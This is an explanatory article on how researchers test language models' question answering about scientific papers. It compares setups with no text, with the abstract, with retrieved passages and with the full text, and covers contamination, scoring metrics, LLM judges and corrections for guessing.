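# Testing whether language models can answer questions about a scientific paper, with and without the text

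## What it means to ask a language model about a paper

In scientific question answering, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) answers questions about a research paper. Researchers publish more than anyone can read, and someone who needs a single fact from a paper, or a reviewer who wonders whether it already addresses an objection, would often rather ask a model than search the text. The task also serves as a test of reading comprehension, but what a score measures depends on whether the tester gives the model the whole paper, a few passages, the title and abstract, or nothing.

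For example, Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025), in *PeerQA*, present a collection of questions that peer reviewers raised about scientific articles, with answers from the articles' authors. To build it, the researchers had to turn PDF files into plain text, so one could ask which tool they used. The answer is GROBID, a program that converts PDFs of scholarly articles into structured text. It appears in section 3.1, in a paragraph on how the researchers processed the articles, but not in the abstract.

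### The same question in four setups

In the closed-book (question-only) setup, the prompt contains the question and an instruction, such as to answer briefly, but no text from the paper. The wording of the question therefore matters. "Which tool did the authors use to extract the text of the articles?" could be about many papers, and a model can do little more than name a tool that such authors tend to use. If the tester instead writes "Which tool did PeerQA use to extract the text of the articles?", the question identifies the paper, and the model may be able to recall something about it.

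The title-and-abstract setup adds the paper's title and abstract, but not the body. In the example, the model now has the dataset's name and some facts about it: 579 question-answer pairs, 208 articles, and questions taken from peer reviews. These details don't include the answer, but they make it much clearer which paper this is and what kind of work its authors had to do. In *SCIDQA*, Singh, Sarkar and Cohan (2024) ran all four setups on one set of questions, and they call this one partially closed-book. They included it to find out whether a little extra information helps a model recall what it needs. They also point out that an abstract sometimes contains the answer outright, so the setup is not a pure test of recall.

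In the retrieval setup, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, the model answers from passages that a search step picks from the paper. The tester cuts the paper into short pieces, a ranking program scores each piece against the question, and the top few go into the prompt. A simple ranking program scores a piece by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. In the example, the sentence with the answer shares words with the question ("extract", "text"), but so do other passages in the paper, including one about extracting questions from reviews and one that mentions better PDF extraction tools as a hope for future work. If the search step ranks those passages higher and leaves out the sentence with the answer, the model gets text from the paper that doesn't help it answer the question.

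The full-text setup gives the model the whole paper, in one prompt or in segments. This text contains the answer unless the conversion from PDF lost it. The model could still pick the wrong answer, because the paper names several pieces of software: GROBID for the text of the articles, the language model InstructGPT for rewriting the reviewers' questions, and BERTopic for sorting the questions by topic.

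### Tokens, context windows and the length of a paper

The full-text setup depends on how much text a model can take in, which is measured in tokens. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one, such as the name of a piece of software, is several. Gartenberg (2024), in *What is a long context window?*, a Google explainer, describes tokens as the smallest building blocks a model processes, which can also be parts of an image or a video. As a rule of thumb, four tokens make about three words. Qué!'s *Gemini 4 'Argon' ya responde con un millón de tokens* (2026), a Spanish news report, uses the same rate when it puts a million tokens at about 750,000 words. Different models use different tokenizers, so the same paper can have somewhat different lengths in tokens.

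The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. It has to hold the paper, the instructions, the question, and often the answer. Text that doesn't fit is not part of the model's input.

Baumgärtner and colleagues found that the articles in their collection average 11,723 tokens, counted with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3. By the rule of thumb, that is a little under 9,000 words, though the real number is probably lower because equations and numbers break into many small tokens. Most of these articles are conference papers in machine learning and language processing. A long journal article or a paper with a thick appendix can be much longer.

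Many models of 2023 could not take in 12,000 tokens at once. Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in July of that year and that researchers used widely, had a window of 4,096 tokens, about a third of the average paper. Some models had longer windows. LongChat, one of the 2023 models that Singh and colleagues tested, is labelled "32k", enough for more than two such papers. But even in late 2024, they wrote that research papers exceed the typical model's window. Researchers therefore often had to use a retrieval step to give a model the relevant part of a paper. The alternative was to cut the paper into segments and ask the model the question about each one.

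The strongest models of late 2026 far exceed this limit. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, from November, has a window of one million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is enough for about 85 papers of average length. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and up to 128,000 for the answer. These figures come from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry that draws on OpenAI's model pages. Google's models are in the same range, and TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* lists one million tokens for the mid-range model. At Fable's list price of $8 per million input tokens, sending the average paper with a question costs about nine cents.

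So users can now choose whether to give a model retrieved passages or the full text of a single paper. Older test results often come from a time when users didn't have that choice, which matters when comparing them with newer ones. Mai and Attia, in *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford leaderboard covering ten models with context windows from 300,000 to 10 million tokens, warn that a model may accept a long input without handling it well, so only a test can show how well it uses the text.

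### What the model brings with it

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts the next token in its training text well. The model no longer has access to that text afterwards, but its parameters retain traces of much of it. Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in this way and can produce without being shown a source. It includes general facts about a field, such as that GROBID is a tool for processing scholarly PDFs. It can also include details of a particular paper, especially if many other texts repeat them. The parameters do not record where each fact came from, so a model that gives a source for something it recalls may well be producing a plausible reference rather than reporting where it learned the fact.

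A model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, gives a rough idea of which papers could be in its training data. TrustList gives 18 May 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its entry *Claude Fable 5.2* gives June 2026 for that model. The articles used in PeerQA came out between 2016 and 2023, and the PeerQA paper itself in 2025, so any of them may be in either model's training data. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a given paper is there, because the companies do not publish lists of what they trained on.

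This leads to the problem of contamination, the presence of a test's papers, questions or answers in a model's training data. If only the paper was there, the model may remember some of its content but will still have to work out the answer to a new question. If the question and its answer were there too, the model may need to do little more than repeat the answer. Tests built from peer reviews are particularly at risk because many reviews and authors' replies are public on OpenReview, a website where conferences handle submissions. Singh and colleagues favoured newer papers for this reason. They also rewrote the questions and answers heavily, which makes a word-for-word match with the training data less likely but leaves the facts unchanged. They concede that in the closed-book setup, contamination is hard to distinguish from knowledge the model has legitimately retained, especially when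 the developer does not disclose the training data.

How much this contamination matters depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to know which tool PeerQA used doesn't much care whether the model recalled the answer from training or found it in the text. But the score on a contaminated test is a poor guide to how the model will do on a paper that came out last week or an unpublished manuscript, because the model won't have seen either in training.

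### Where a correct answer can come from

Suppose the model answers "GROBID". This earns full marks because it matches the reference answer, which is the answer (usually written by a person) that a model's answer is scored against. The model could have arrived at it in at least five ways, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

The model may remember the paper or something others wrote about it, or it may instead know the field. GROBID dates from 2008 and is a common choice for converting PDFs, so a model with no exposure to PeerQA could still name it as the likeliest tool. Such a guess is right partly by luck. Singh and colleagues built a similar collection from peer reviews only a few months earlier, but they converted the PDFs with Nougat, a neural network that works from an image of the page. A model that answered "GROBID" for both collections would be right about PeerQA and wrong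 about the other, and a tester who asked only about PeerQA would miss the error.

A model can also guess the answer, which overlaps with using knowledge of the field but requires even less knowledge. Random guessing gets, on average, half of yes-or-no questions right and a quarter of multiple-choice questions with four options. Open questions are harder to guess, but a model can still guess some of them correctly because there are often only a few plausible answers.

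A question can also contain an unintended hint. From "How did the authors deal with paragraphs that GROBID missed?", a reader can learn which tool was used and that it sometimes fails. Reviewers write their questions in the middle of a longer argument, so a question taken out of a review often makes no sense alone. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each question using the three sentences before it. Some such step is hard to avoid, but the added context may also narrow down the answer.

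Finally, the model may answer from the text by finding the sentence in section 3.1 and using it. This is what most people mean when they say that a model has read a paper. An answer can also draw on more than one source. Explaining why the authors preferred one method to another, for example, may require both a sentence from the paper and background that the paper takes for granted. Singh and colleagues count the use of such background as part of the task.

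The four setups leave these sources open as follows.

| Possible source | Question only | Title and abstract | Retrieved passages | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the paper | Open, chiefly if the question identifies the paper | Open, and easier, since the title identifies it | Open | Open |
| Knowledge of the field | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| A guess | Open | Open, with fewer plausible answers | Open | Open |
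| A hint in the question | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| The paper's text | Closed | Abstract only | Only the passages the search step picked | Open |

Giving the model more of the paper adds a source it can draw answers from but removes none of the others. A tester can tell the model to answer only from the supplied text, but a correct answer looks the same whether or not the model followed that instruction. A model that scores high in the full-text setup might therefore have done nearly as well without the paper. Only the closed-book setup completely rules out one of the five sources, text in the prompt. A correct answer there could still have come from any of the other four, and the score does not distinguish between them.

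Wrong answers are ambiguous too, especially when the model works from retrieved passages. If the model names the wrong tool, it may have misread the right passage, or the search step may not have retrieved it. And if the search step fails but the model gets the correct answer, "GROBID", from elsewhere, the test still records a success for the whole system.

Comparing a model's answers to the same questions with and without the paper helps a great deal in separating reading from memory, but it does not separate them completely. If the paper was in the model's training data, its title, terminology and method names can prompt the model to recall things that the questions alone did not bring up. Some of the improvement may then come from memory rather than from reading.

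## Where the questions come from and how answers are scored

Two tests that use the same text can produce different results for how well a model reads, because different people wrote the questions or the testers marked the answers differently. Question writers who have seen only the abstract have to ask about things that such papers usually contain, while those who have read the whole paper can ask about a detail in section 4 but have to mention enough of that section for the question to make sense.

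### Writers who saw only the abstract

*A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) introduced QASPER, a collection of 5,049 questions on 1,585 papers. Twenty-five hired graduate students and freelancers in natural language processing chose papers that interested them, saw only the title and abstract, and wrote down what they still wanted to know, leaving out anything the abstract already answered. A separate group of 51 people then read the full papers. They either wrote a short answer to each question and marked the paragraphs, tables or figures that held it, or marked the question as unanswerable.

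The question writers didn't know the answers, so they were unlikely to give them away, but they also didn't know what was unusual about the paper. Dasigi and colleagues sampled 200 questions and found that a third would fit most papers in the field, such as "What datasets do they use?". The rest apply to only one paper, such as "What other political events are included in the database?", but even that question doesn't name the database. *EGT-KG* (2026), a study of search methods for scientific questions, notes that QASPER's questions often use pronouns where a precise term would be needed. A model given only the question can't tell who "they" are, so a low closed-book score on QASPER is weak evidence that the model doesn't remember the paper.

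The people who wrote QASPER's questions hadn't seen the wording of the papers' bodies. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) reports that BM25, a standard program that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, put a passage containing the answer first for only 22.7% of QASPER's questions. This makes QASPER a hard test for a search step.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *QASA*, call most of the questions shallow and attribute this to the abstract-only design. That seems fair for the question about datasets, whose answer is a list of names. But a simple question can take a lot of reading. Dasigi and colleagues found that 55.5% of the answers based only on text draw on more than one paragraph.

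### Readers, reviewers and language models as writers

For their own collection, also called QASA, Lee and colleagues asked people to read a whole paper or selected sections, and suggested they write at least one question for each subsection. They also recruited 17 researchers to write questions about their own papers. This gave 1,798 questions about AI papers, of which 39% were "deep" questions, on topics such as causes, consequences and procedures. Lee and colleagues later found that 244 of the questions had no answer in the paper and moved them to a separate file.

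Many of these questions reveal part of the paper's content. One reads "They claim that LSTM can synthesize unseen compositions. Is this true?" (an LSTM is a type of neural network). A model without the text could say yes and would probably be right. Another question states that the validation set is 15% of the data and asks how many items that is, so a model needs only the size of the dataset to work out the answer. A third asks why the authors used a large language model to classify the relations between concepts, and a model could answer with the usual reasons for choosing that method. Lee and colleagues asked the question writers to record the sentence that prompted each question, and told them not to choose one that contained the answer. This helps prevent the most obvious leaks, but it doesn't stop a question from giving away the kind of information in these examples.

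QASA's papers are also famous. Lee and colleagues took some from a large archive, keeping only those published after 2015 with more than 100 citations. One question is about how the papers on BERT and RoBERTa, two very widely used language models, differ on the value of a particular training task. Many later papers repeat the answer, so a model could give it without either paper in the prompt.

Baumgärtner and colleagues and Singh and colleagues used questions from peer reviewers, who have also read the paper but ask because it left them in doubt. Singh and colleagues point out that authors sometimes respond to a reviewer by writing the answer into the final version, which makes the question much easier to answer from that version than from the first. Reviewers' questions are also long once an editor has added the missing context. They average 24 words in Singh and colleagues' collection,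 against 16 in QASA and 9 in QASPER, which leaves more room for a hint.

*SciMRC* (2023) has 6,057 question-answer pairs on 741 papers. Its writers read different material depending on the kind of reader they represented, so that their knowledge would vary.

Finally, a program can write the questions. Older methods took a sentence from a paper, hid one term and asked the model to restore it. Researchers could make millions of questions this way, but Singh and colleagues show that the answers in one such biomedical collection average under two words. A language model can now write more natural questions. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used one to generate question-answer pairs from 10,000 AI papers, though for training rather than testing. This method makes it practical to write new questions for papers that came out last week, which helps against contamination. But like QASA's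 readers, the model has the answer in front of it when it writes, so its questions can borrow the wording of the passage that a search step is supposed to find.

Weaker models may also ask mostly about the beginning of a paper. *IntelliAsk* (2026), a study of reviewer-style questions, measured the share of a question's words that come from the first page. That share was fairly low for human reviewers and for two strong 2025 models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, blind raters found clear gaps in quality between o3's questions and the reviewers'.

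### Scoring one short answer

The question about which tool PeerQA used shows how the scoring methods differ. Suppose the reference answer is "GROBID extracts the text from the PDFs". One model answers "The authors converted the PDF files with GROBID", which is right. Another answers "Nougat extracts the text from the PDFs", which is wrong, though all but one of its words match the reference.

QASPER scores answers with token F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. The program first puts both texts in lower case and removes punctuation and articles, which leaves five words in the reference, "grobid extracts text from pdfs". Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The right answer has six words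 left and shares only "grobid" with the reference, since "pdf" and "pdfs" count as different words. Its precision is 1/6, its recall 1/5 and its F1 0.18. The wrong answer has five words left and shares four of them with the reference, so its F1 is 0.80. If a question has several reference answers, the program keeps the highest score.

ROUGE comes from research on summaries and works in much the same way, but usually keeps the articles. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. All three again favour the wrong answer:

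| Score | Right answer, new wording | Wrong answer, copied wording |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Judge that checks the tool's name | 1 | 0 |

The example is contrived, but real answers can also be correct and score poorly. Lee and colleagues examined 50 answers with very low ROUGE-L scores from each of two systems. About a quarter were correct but worded differently from the reference, and in another 10% the human reference was wrong. Dasigi and colleagues checked 67 answers with an F1 below 0.10 and found only four that were correct, perhaps because QASPER's answers are much shorter and can be phrased in fewer ways. Singh and colleagues report an average answer length of 18 words in QASPER and 45 in QASA.

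BERTScore and BLEURT are meant to compare meaning instead of words. For BERTScore, a language model turns each word of both texts into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. The program pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text and averages these similarities into a precision, a recall and an F1. BLEURT is a model trained on people's ratings of how well one sentence conveys the meaning of another. It takes both texts and outputs a single number. Either method can score "converted the PDF files" as close to "extracts the text from the PDFs". But "Nougat" and "GROBID" are names for the same kind of tool and appear in the same place in the sentence, so exchanging one for the other may lower the score only slightly. These scores tend to be too high for answers that are on topic but wrong.

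Exact match gives a point only if the answer is identical to the reference after the same clean-up. With our full-sentence reference, both models get zero. Shortening the reference to "GROBID" helps, but "They used GROBID" still fails. Testers can soften the rule. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026), a study of how to train new documents into a model, lets the model offer up to five ranked answers to questions from the biomedical collection BioASQ. The strict score requires the first answer to match the reference or a listed synonym, while the lenient score accepts a match in any of the answers, so a model can get credit for one lucky guess in five.

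In a multiple-choice test, the model picks one of several options and gets a point if it is the right one. *Easy, Reproducible and Quality-Controlled Data Collection with CROWDAQ* (Ning, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses this format for exams that screen human annotators, because a program can mark them. A model can also earn points by guessing. With four options, the usual correction for chance turns a raw score of 70% into (70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 60%. This correction assumes blind guessing, but a model can sometimes rule out options without the paper. If a question asks which tool was used to convert PDFs, and the options are GROBID, InstructGPT, BERTopic and Llama, a model that knows the field can rule out the last three because none of them converts PDFs.

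An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, can follow instructions that fit the question. For our example, a rubric (a written list of criteria) could give one point for naming GROBID and nothing for anything else. Rubrics are usually broader. In the tests of *ScholarStack* (2026), a system from Alibaba that turns papers into a store of facts, GPT-6 Astra graded answers to questions that span several papers. It gave 0 to 4 points each for correctness, completeness, synthesis across papers, calibration (whether the answer is as confident as the evidence allows) and directness. The judge was not shown which setup produced an answer, and it graded against a fixed set of evidence.

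Even so, broad rubrics give points for form. When the answering model got the full papers, its answers averaged 1.11 out of 4 for correctness but 3.01 for directness, so directness made up more than a third of their total score. Judges also tend to favour long answers. For a different task, *ScholarStack*'s testers told the judge not to reward verbosity. *AirQA* (2025), a collection of questions about AI papers, uses fixed scoring rules for most questions and a language model only for long answers. It warns that the language model's scores may shift as developers update the model.

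### QASPER's scores in 2021 and now

In 2021, Dasigi and colleagues tested models on whole papers. The best was LED, a small model they trained on part of QASPER, which had an F1 of 33.6, against 60.9 for people. The human figure measures how closely people's answers matched one another, not how many were correct. The researchers scored each person's answer against the others' and averaged the results, so two correct answers in different words count as partial disagreement. They call the figure a lower bound because each person's answer had fewer reference answers to match than a model's did, and specialists would probably have done better.

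That gap has closed. *ScholarStack* reports 61.5 for Qwen3.8-Max, one of Alibaba's models, with the full text in the prompt. The breakdown by type of answer is more informative than the total:

| Type of answer | LED, question only (2021) | LED, full text (2021) | Qwen3.8-Max, full text (2026) | People (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the text | 5.9 | 30.0 | 66.0 | 58.9 |
| In the annotator's words | 7.4 | 15.0 | 27.0 | 39.7 |
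| Yes or no | 66.4 | 68.9 | 69.5 | 79.0 |
| Unanswerable | 66.7 | 45.0 | 92.0 | 69.4 |
| All | 22.5 | 33.6 | 61.5 | 60.9 |

Qwen3.8-Max scores higher than people at copying the right words from a paper and at identifying questions the paper doesn't answer. It scores lower on questions that annotators answered in their own words, but token F1 is least reliable for these, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from misunderstanding and how much from wording. It also scores lower at selecting the paragraphs that contain the evidence, with an F1 of 60.2 against 71.6 for people. The comparison is not exact because the human figures come from a subset of the test questions. QASPER has also been public since 2021, so its questions and answers may well be in the model's training data.

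The first column shows how well a model can score without reading the paper. LED scored 22.5 from the question alone, about two thirds of its full-text score. Judging by how common each type of answer is in QASPER, roughly three quarters of those points come from yes-or-no and unanswerable questions, where a model can be right by always giving the same reply. Giving LED the paper raised its score fivefold on questions whose answers are copied from the text. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* leaves out QASPER's unanswerable questions because success on them measures whether a model declines to answer, not what it knows about the paper.

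The yes-or-no scores have barely changed in five years. The 2021 model without the paper scores only three points below the 2026 model with it. The scoring rule could again explain some of this, since "Yes, in section 4" gets an F1 of 0.40 when the reference is "Yes".

### How the score changes a comparison between setups

Testers often want to know the context gain, the score with the paper's text minus the score without it on the same questions. Suppose a model knows from training that PeerQA used GROBID. Without the paper, it answers "The authors converted the PDF files with GROBID" and gets an F1 of 0.18. With the paper, it copies "GROBID extracts the text from the PDFs" and gets 1.00. The context gain is 0.82, even though both answers are right and the model learned only the wording from the text.

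A word-overlap score will tend to overstate what the text contributes in any collection whose reference answers stay close to the paper's wording. About half of QASPER's answers are copied from the text. Singh and colleagues found that 52% of QASA's answers share more than 80% of their words with the paper, compared with 25% of the answers in their own collection.

A lenient judge errs in the opposite direction. Without the paper, a model might write that the study used an established tool for parsing scholarly PDFs, which preserves the structure of each article. That answer is fluent, relevant and probably true, but it doesn't answer the question. If the judge gives it three points out of five, the closed-book score goes up and the context gain shrinks. Singh and colleagues' judge assessed grammar, relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and an answer can do well on the first two even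 if the model hasn't seen the paper.

Their results depend heavily on which score is used. When they gave Llama 2 7B the full text instead of only the question, its ROUGE-1 rose from 7.3 to 44.1 but its BLEURT fell from 53.1 to 36.3. These changes aren't due to the text alone, because in the full-text setup a second model also picked the best of several candidate answers. The ranking of models depends on the score as well. With the full text, the judge rated GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2 13B highest, but both were among the bottom four of 18 models on ROUGE-1.

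Answer length also complicates the comparison, because a model without the paper may write anything from one word to a page. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* therefore reports recall, which measures whether the right content appears in the answer, separately from precision, which measures how much of the answer is padding. Neither is enough alone. For example, when the correct answer is "GROBID", a model can get full recall by listing every PDF tool it can name.

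### Do LLM judges agree with experts?

Model judges avoid the worst faults of word counting, but their verdicts still need to be checked against those of people who know the subject. Several studies from 2026 did this, though on tasks other than answering questions about a paper. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, about as well as the experts' scores correlated with each other (0.57). The correlation for Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker judge, was 0.43. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and human experts choose the better of two research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other (58%).

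These results reflect the experts as much as the judges. Random choices between two reports would agree about 50% of the time, so 58% is a low standard, and the study used only ten pairs. Matching the experts on a question where they hardly agree is not strong evidence that a judge is right.

LLM judges can also fail where experts do agree. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts compared research questions by how non-obvious they were and agreed with each other 60% of the time. LLM judges agreed with one another 52% of the time but with the experts as little as 22% of the time, so using several judges would not have revealed the problem.

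Novelty, however, is a matter of taste and has no reference answer. Marking an answer about a paper is usually more like a task in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), where a judge decided whether a model's formula matched the published one. Five experts relabelled a sample of the decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This is a reason to trust a judge more when it has a reference answer and a narrow question.

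Scores for answers to open questions about scientific papers can depend on which model judges them. *EGT-KG* used two models to grade the same system's answers to questions about a building material made from soil and biopolymers. GPT-4o gave the system 86.0 points out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 81.7. The paper treats such scores as a way to rank systems under the same judge, not as a measure of how useful the answers would be to a scientist.

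## Asking with no paper, or with only its title and abstract

The closed-book setup comes from research on general knowledge. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) measured how much a language model could answer from its parameters alone, and compared the task to an exam that students take without their books. They used T5, a Google model that had learned to fill in missing words in web text, in four sizes from 220 million to 11 billion parameters. They trained each one further on questions paired with answers, then tested it on questions from web searches and quiz leagues. They left out the sources that these question sets provide for the answers.

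Larger models answered more questions correctly. On the quiz questions, the smallest T5 scored 29.1% and the largest 50.1%, which rose to 60.5% after extra training on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates hidden. On one collection of web searches, the best version scored 35.2%, not far below the 41.5% of the best system that could look things up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this relation to estimate a model's size from the number of facts it can recall.

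The scores on web-search questions were probably too low. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that the scoring program had marked wrong. Twenty were right but worded differently from the reference answer, and another 20 were right but missing from the list of accepted answers. Seventeen of the questions made no sense without a date or a particular article. Correcting for these problems raised the model's score from the mid-thirties to 57.8%.

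Roberts and colleagues treated a high closed-book score as a good result. In a test of reading, a high closed-book score means that many of the questions don't require reading, so testers now also run the closed-book setup as a control. *EpiQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) did this with multiple-choice questions about articles on tropical diseases. For questions about facts stated in the article, the share of exactly right answers fell from 0.78 with the article to 0.12 without it. Some questions still don't need the article. One published example asks which outcome measure the World Health Organization recommends for testing drugs against intestinal worms. The answer, the egg reduction rate, is official guidance that a model could have learned from many other texts.

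Models kept more of their score in the other two parts of the test, where the options themselves give clues to the answer. One question asks what effect a drug had on macaques infected with Marburg virus. The correct option is that survival improved markedly, and one wrong option is that the drug may impair immunity. A model that has never seen the article could choose correctly because published studies of a treatment tend to report that it worked.

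### Running the test

The tester removes only the paper's text and keeps the questions, any answer options, the answer format and the scoring rule the same. If the aim is to test memory, the questions have to name the paper.

The tester also has to decide whether the model may decline to answer. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search* (2026), a study of questions about 800 public PDF documents such as tax forms and annual reports, told models never to refuse. They were to make their best guess at names, dates and numbers from common patterns, and to answer yes-or-no questions at random, which is odd because a random answer doesn't show what the model knows. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, instead told models to rely on prior knowledge and to abstain if they couldn't determine the answer with confidence.

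Forcing a model to guess shows how many points it can get without the text, including by luck, while letting it abstain shows which answers it gives when it doesn't have to answer. Forced guessing is usually the better control, because a model that has the paper but can't find the answer will often guess too.

How many points luck brings depends on the type of answer:

| Type of answer | Expected score from blind guessing |
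|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50%, or more if the model always gives the commoner answer |
| One of four options | 25% |
| One of six options | 17% |
| All the correct options out of six, number unknown | 1.6% |
| Four items in the right order | 4% |
| Open answer | No fixed level |
| Unanswerable question | 100% if the model always declines |

We can correct for lucky guesses by assuming that a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing, and guesses blindly at the rest with a chance *c* of being right each time. Its expected score is then *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so *k* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

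For example, a closed-book test might have 20 yes-or-no questions, 40 questions with four options and 40 open questions. If a model gets 14, 16 and 6 of them right, its raw score is 36%. It scores 70% on the yes-or-no questions, so *k* is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4, which is 8 of the 20 questions. It scores 40% on the four-option questions, so *k* is (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.2, which is 8 of the 40. If we treat the chance of guessing an open answer as zero, the model knows 8 + 8 + 6 = 22 answers, and the other 14 correct answers are lucky guesses.

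The formula counts some answers that a model reached by elimination as knowledge. This matters less for a control than for an exam, since questions that can be answered by elimination don't require the paper either. Scores on open questions are harder to correct for guessing. If most papers in a collection used GROBID, a model that always answers "GROBID" will score well on the question about the conversion tool. A tester could estimate this effect by scoring each answer against the reference answer for a different paper.

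### How much the instruction matters

Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *From Crawled to Published*, ran a closed-book test of GPT-5 mini with two prompts. They were developing a way for AI systems to search the web and wanted to know which of their questions the model could answer without a search. They first used their usual prompt, leaving a blank where the retrieved text would go. In it, they told the model to answer only from that text, not from its own knowledge, and to say so if the text was not enough. The model got no questions right in any of the four question sets. In the second prompt, they told it to answer from its own knowledge. It got 67% right on questions based on Wikipedia, 6% on comparisons between companies' financial filings, and none on single figures from those filings or on a set of difficult web puzzles.

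The model could answer most of the Wikipedia questions from memory, but the first prompt alone would not have shown this, because the model was following the instruction. On the other three sets, the instruction made little or no difference because the model could recall almost nothing.

The two prompts differ in more than whether they ask for a guess, because the first also forbids the model to use its knowledge. The second doesn't force a guess either, since it lets the model reply "I don't know". The 6% suggests that the model used this option. Most of the comparison questions ask which of a few named companies, nine at most, had the highest or lowest figure, so picking one at random would be right at least 11% of the time. With only 50 questions, though, the difference between 6% and 11% is a few answers.

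The result from Wei and colleagues looks similar. Without the article, models scored 0.12 on their factual questions. These had 3.2 options on average and usually one correct answer, so a model that picked one option at random would get roughly a quarter exactly right. Wei and colleagues told the models that a question could have one, several or no correct options, and without the article the models may often have chosen none or too many.

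Models also differ in how often they decline to answer. In *CLADE* (2026), a study of questions about drugs, Qwen2.5-7B declined 59% of one type of question and 32% of another when given no text. The much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B declined under 4%. *LABEL* (2026) shows how this affects scores. Without any text, the smaller model correctly answered 28.1% of questions about when not to use a drug, and the larger one 25.1%. The larger model declined at least half of these questions, while the smaller one rarely declined and got most of them wrong. On questions about what a drug is for, the larger model scored 56% and the smaller one 36%. *LABEL* therefore also reports how often each model declined and how accurate it was when it did answer, both of which are needed to compare closed-book scores across models.

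Another remedy is to penalise wrong answers. For questions with six options, Moharir and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, deducted 0.2 for a wrong one and gave 0 for abstaining. Suppose two models are given 60 such questions and each can answer 12. One abstains on the other 48 and scores 12 points. The other guesses on those 48, getting 8 right and 40 wrong, and also scores 20 − 8 = 12 points. Their raw accuracy is 20% and 33%. With this penalty, blind guessing gains nothing on average, but a model that can rule out an option or two still gains by guessing.

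### Dropping the questions that need no document

Testers can remove questions that models answer correctly without the text. Moharir and colleagues gave all 1,604 of their questions to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the case files, and dropped any question that at least two of the models answered correctly. This removed 190 questions, or 11.8%, and left 1,414.

They call this a contamination filter, but the three models could not have remembered the case files, which are fictional. A program generated the events and a language model wrote them up. The correct answers must have come from luck, from hints in the questions and options, or from general knowledge of how such cases tend to go. Luck can't explain all of them. If three models guess blindly at a question that asks for one of six options, at least two of them will be right about 7% of the time. The test had 392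 such questions, so we would expect to lose about 29 of them by chance.

The same rule would remove many more questions from a yes-or-no test. If three models guess blindly, at least two of them will be right half the time, so the filter would throw out half the questions even if no model knew anything. A tester with mixed answer types needs a different threshold for each type, or should run each model several times with the options in a different order each time.

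On the remaining questions, closed-book accuracy was 5.7%. This understates the share of questions that models can answer without the file, because the filter used the same three models and removed the questions on which they had done well. Moharir and colleagues themselves call the figure biased downward.

This effect can be strong. Suppose three models guess at questions with four options, so each scores 25%. The filter removes the questions that two or three of them got right, which is 10 in every 64. Of the 54 that remain, 27 were answered correctly by no model and 27 by exactly one. Each model therefore has 9 right answers out of 54, or 17%, which looks worse than chance even though all three are only guessing. A fourth model that was not used in the filtering would still score 25%.

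Subtracting such a closed-book score from the score with the text exaggerates the context gain. To avoid this, a tester can report the closed-book score for the full set, or filter with one group of models and measure with another.

Filtering out the questions that models get right without the paper also changes the test, because those questions often have the usual answer. If a tester asked which conversion tool each of the two peer-review collections used, a filter might well drop the question about PeerQA, which used the common tool GROBID, and keep the one about SCIDQA, which used Nougat. The remaining questions, which have unexpected answers, are useful for catching models that default to the usual answer, but they are less like the questions people usually ask about papers.

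*OenoBench* (2026), a test about wine, keeps questions that can be answered without a source and analyses them separately. Its developers first limited these to 25% of the set, but raised the limit to 50% after finding that their panel of models classed more questions as answerable without a source than people did.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search* tested six leading models of 2025 closed-book and forced them to guess. They got between 9.1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 15.2% (GPT-5) of the test questions right, with an average of 11.2%. The study attributes about 3 percentage points of the average to chance and the other 8 to contamination.

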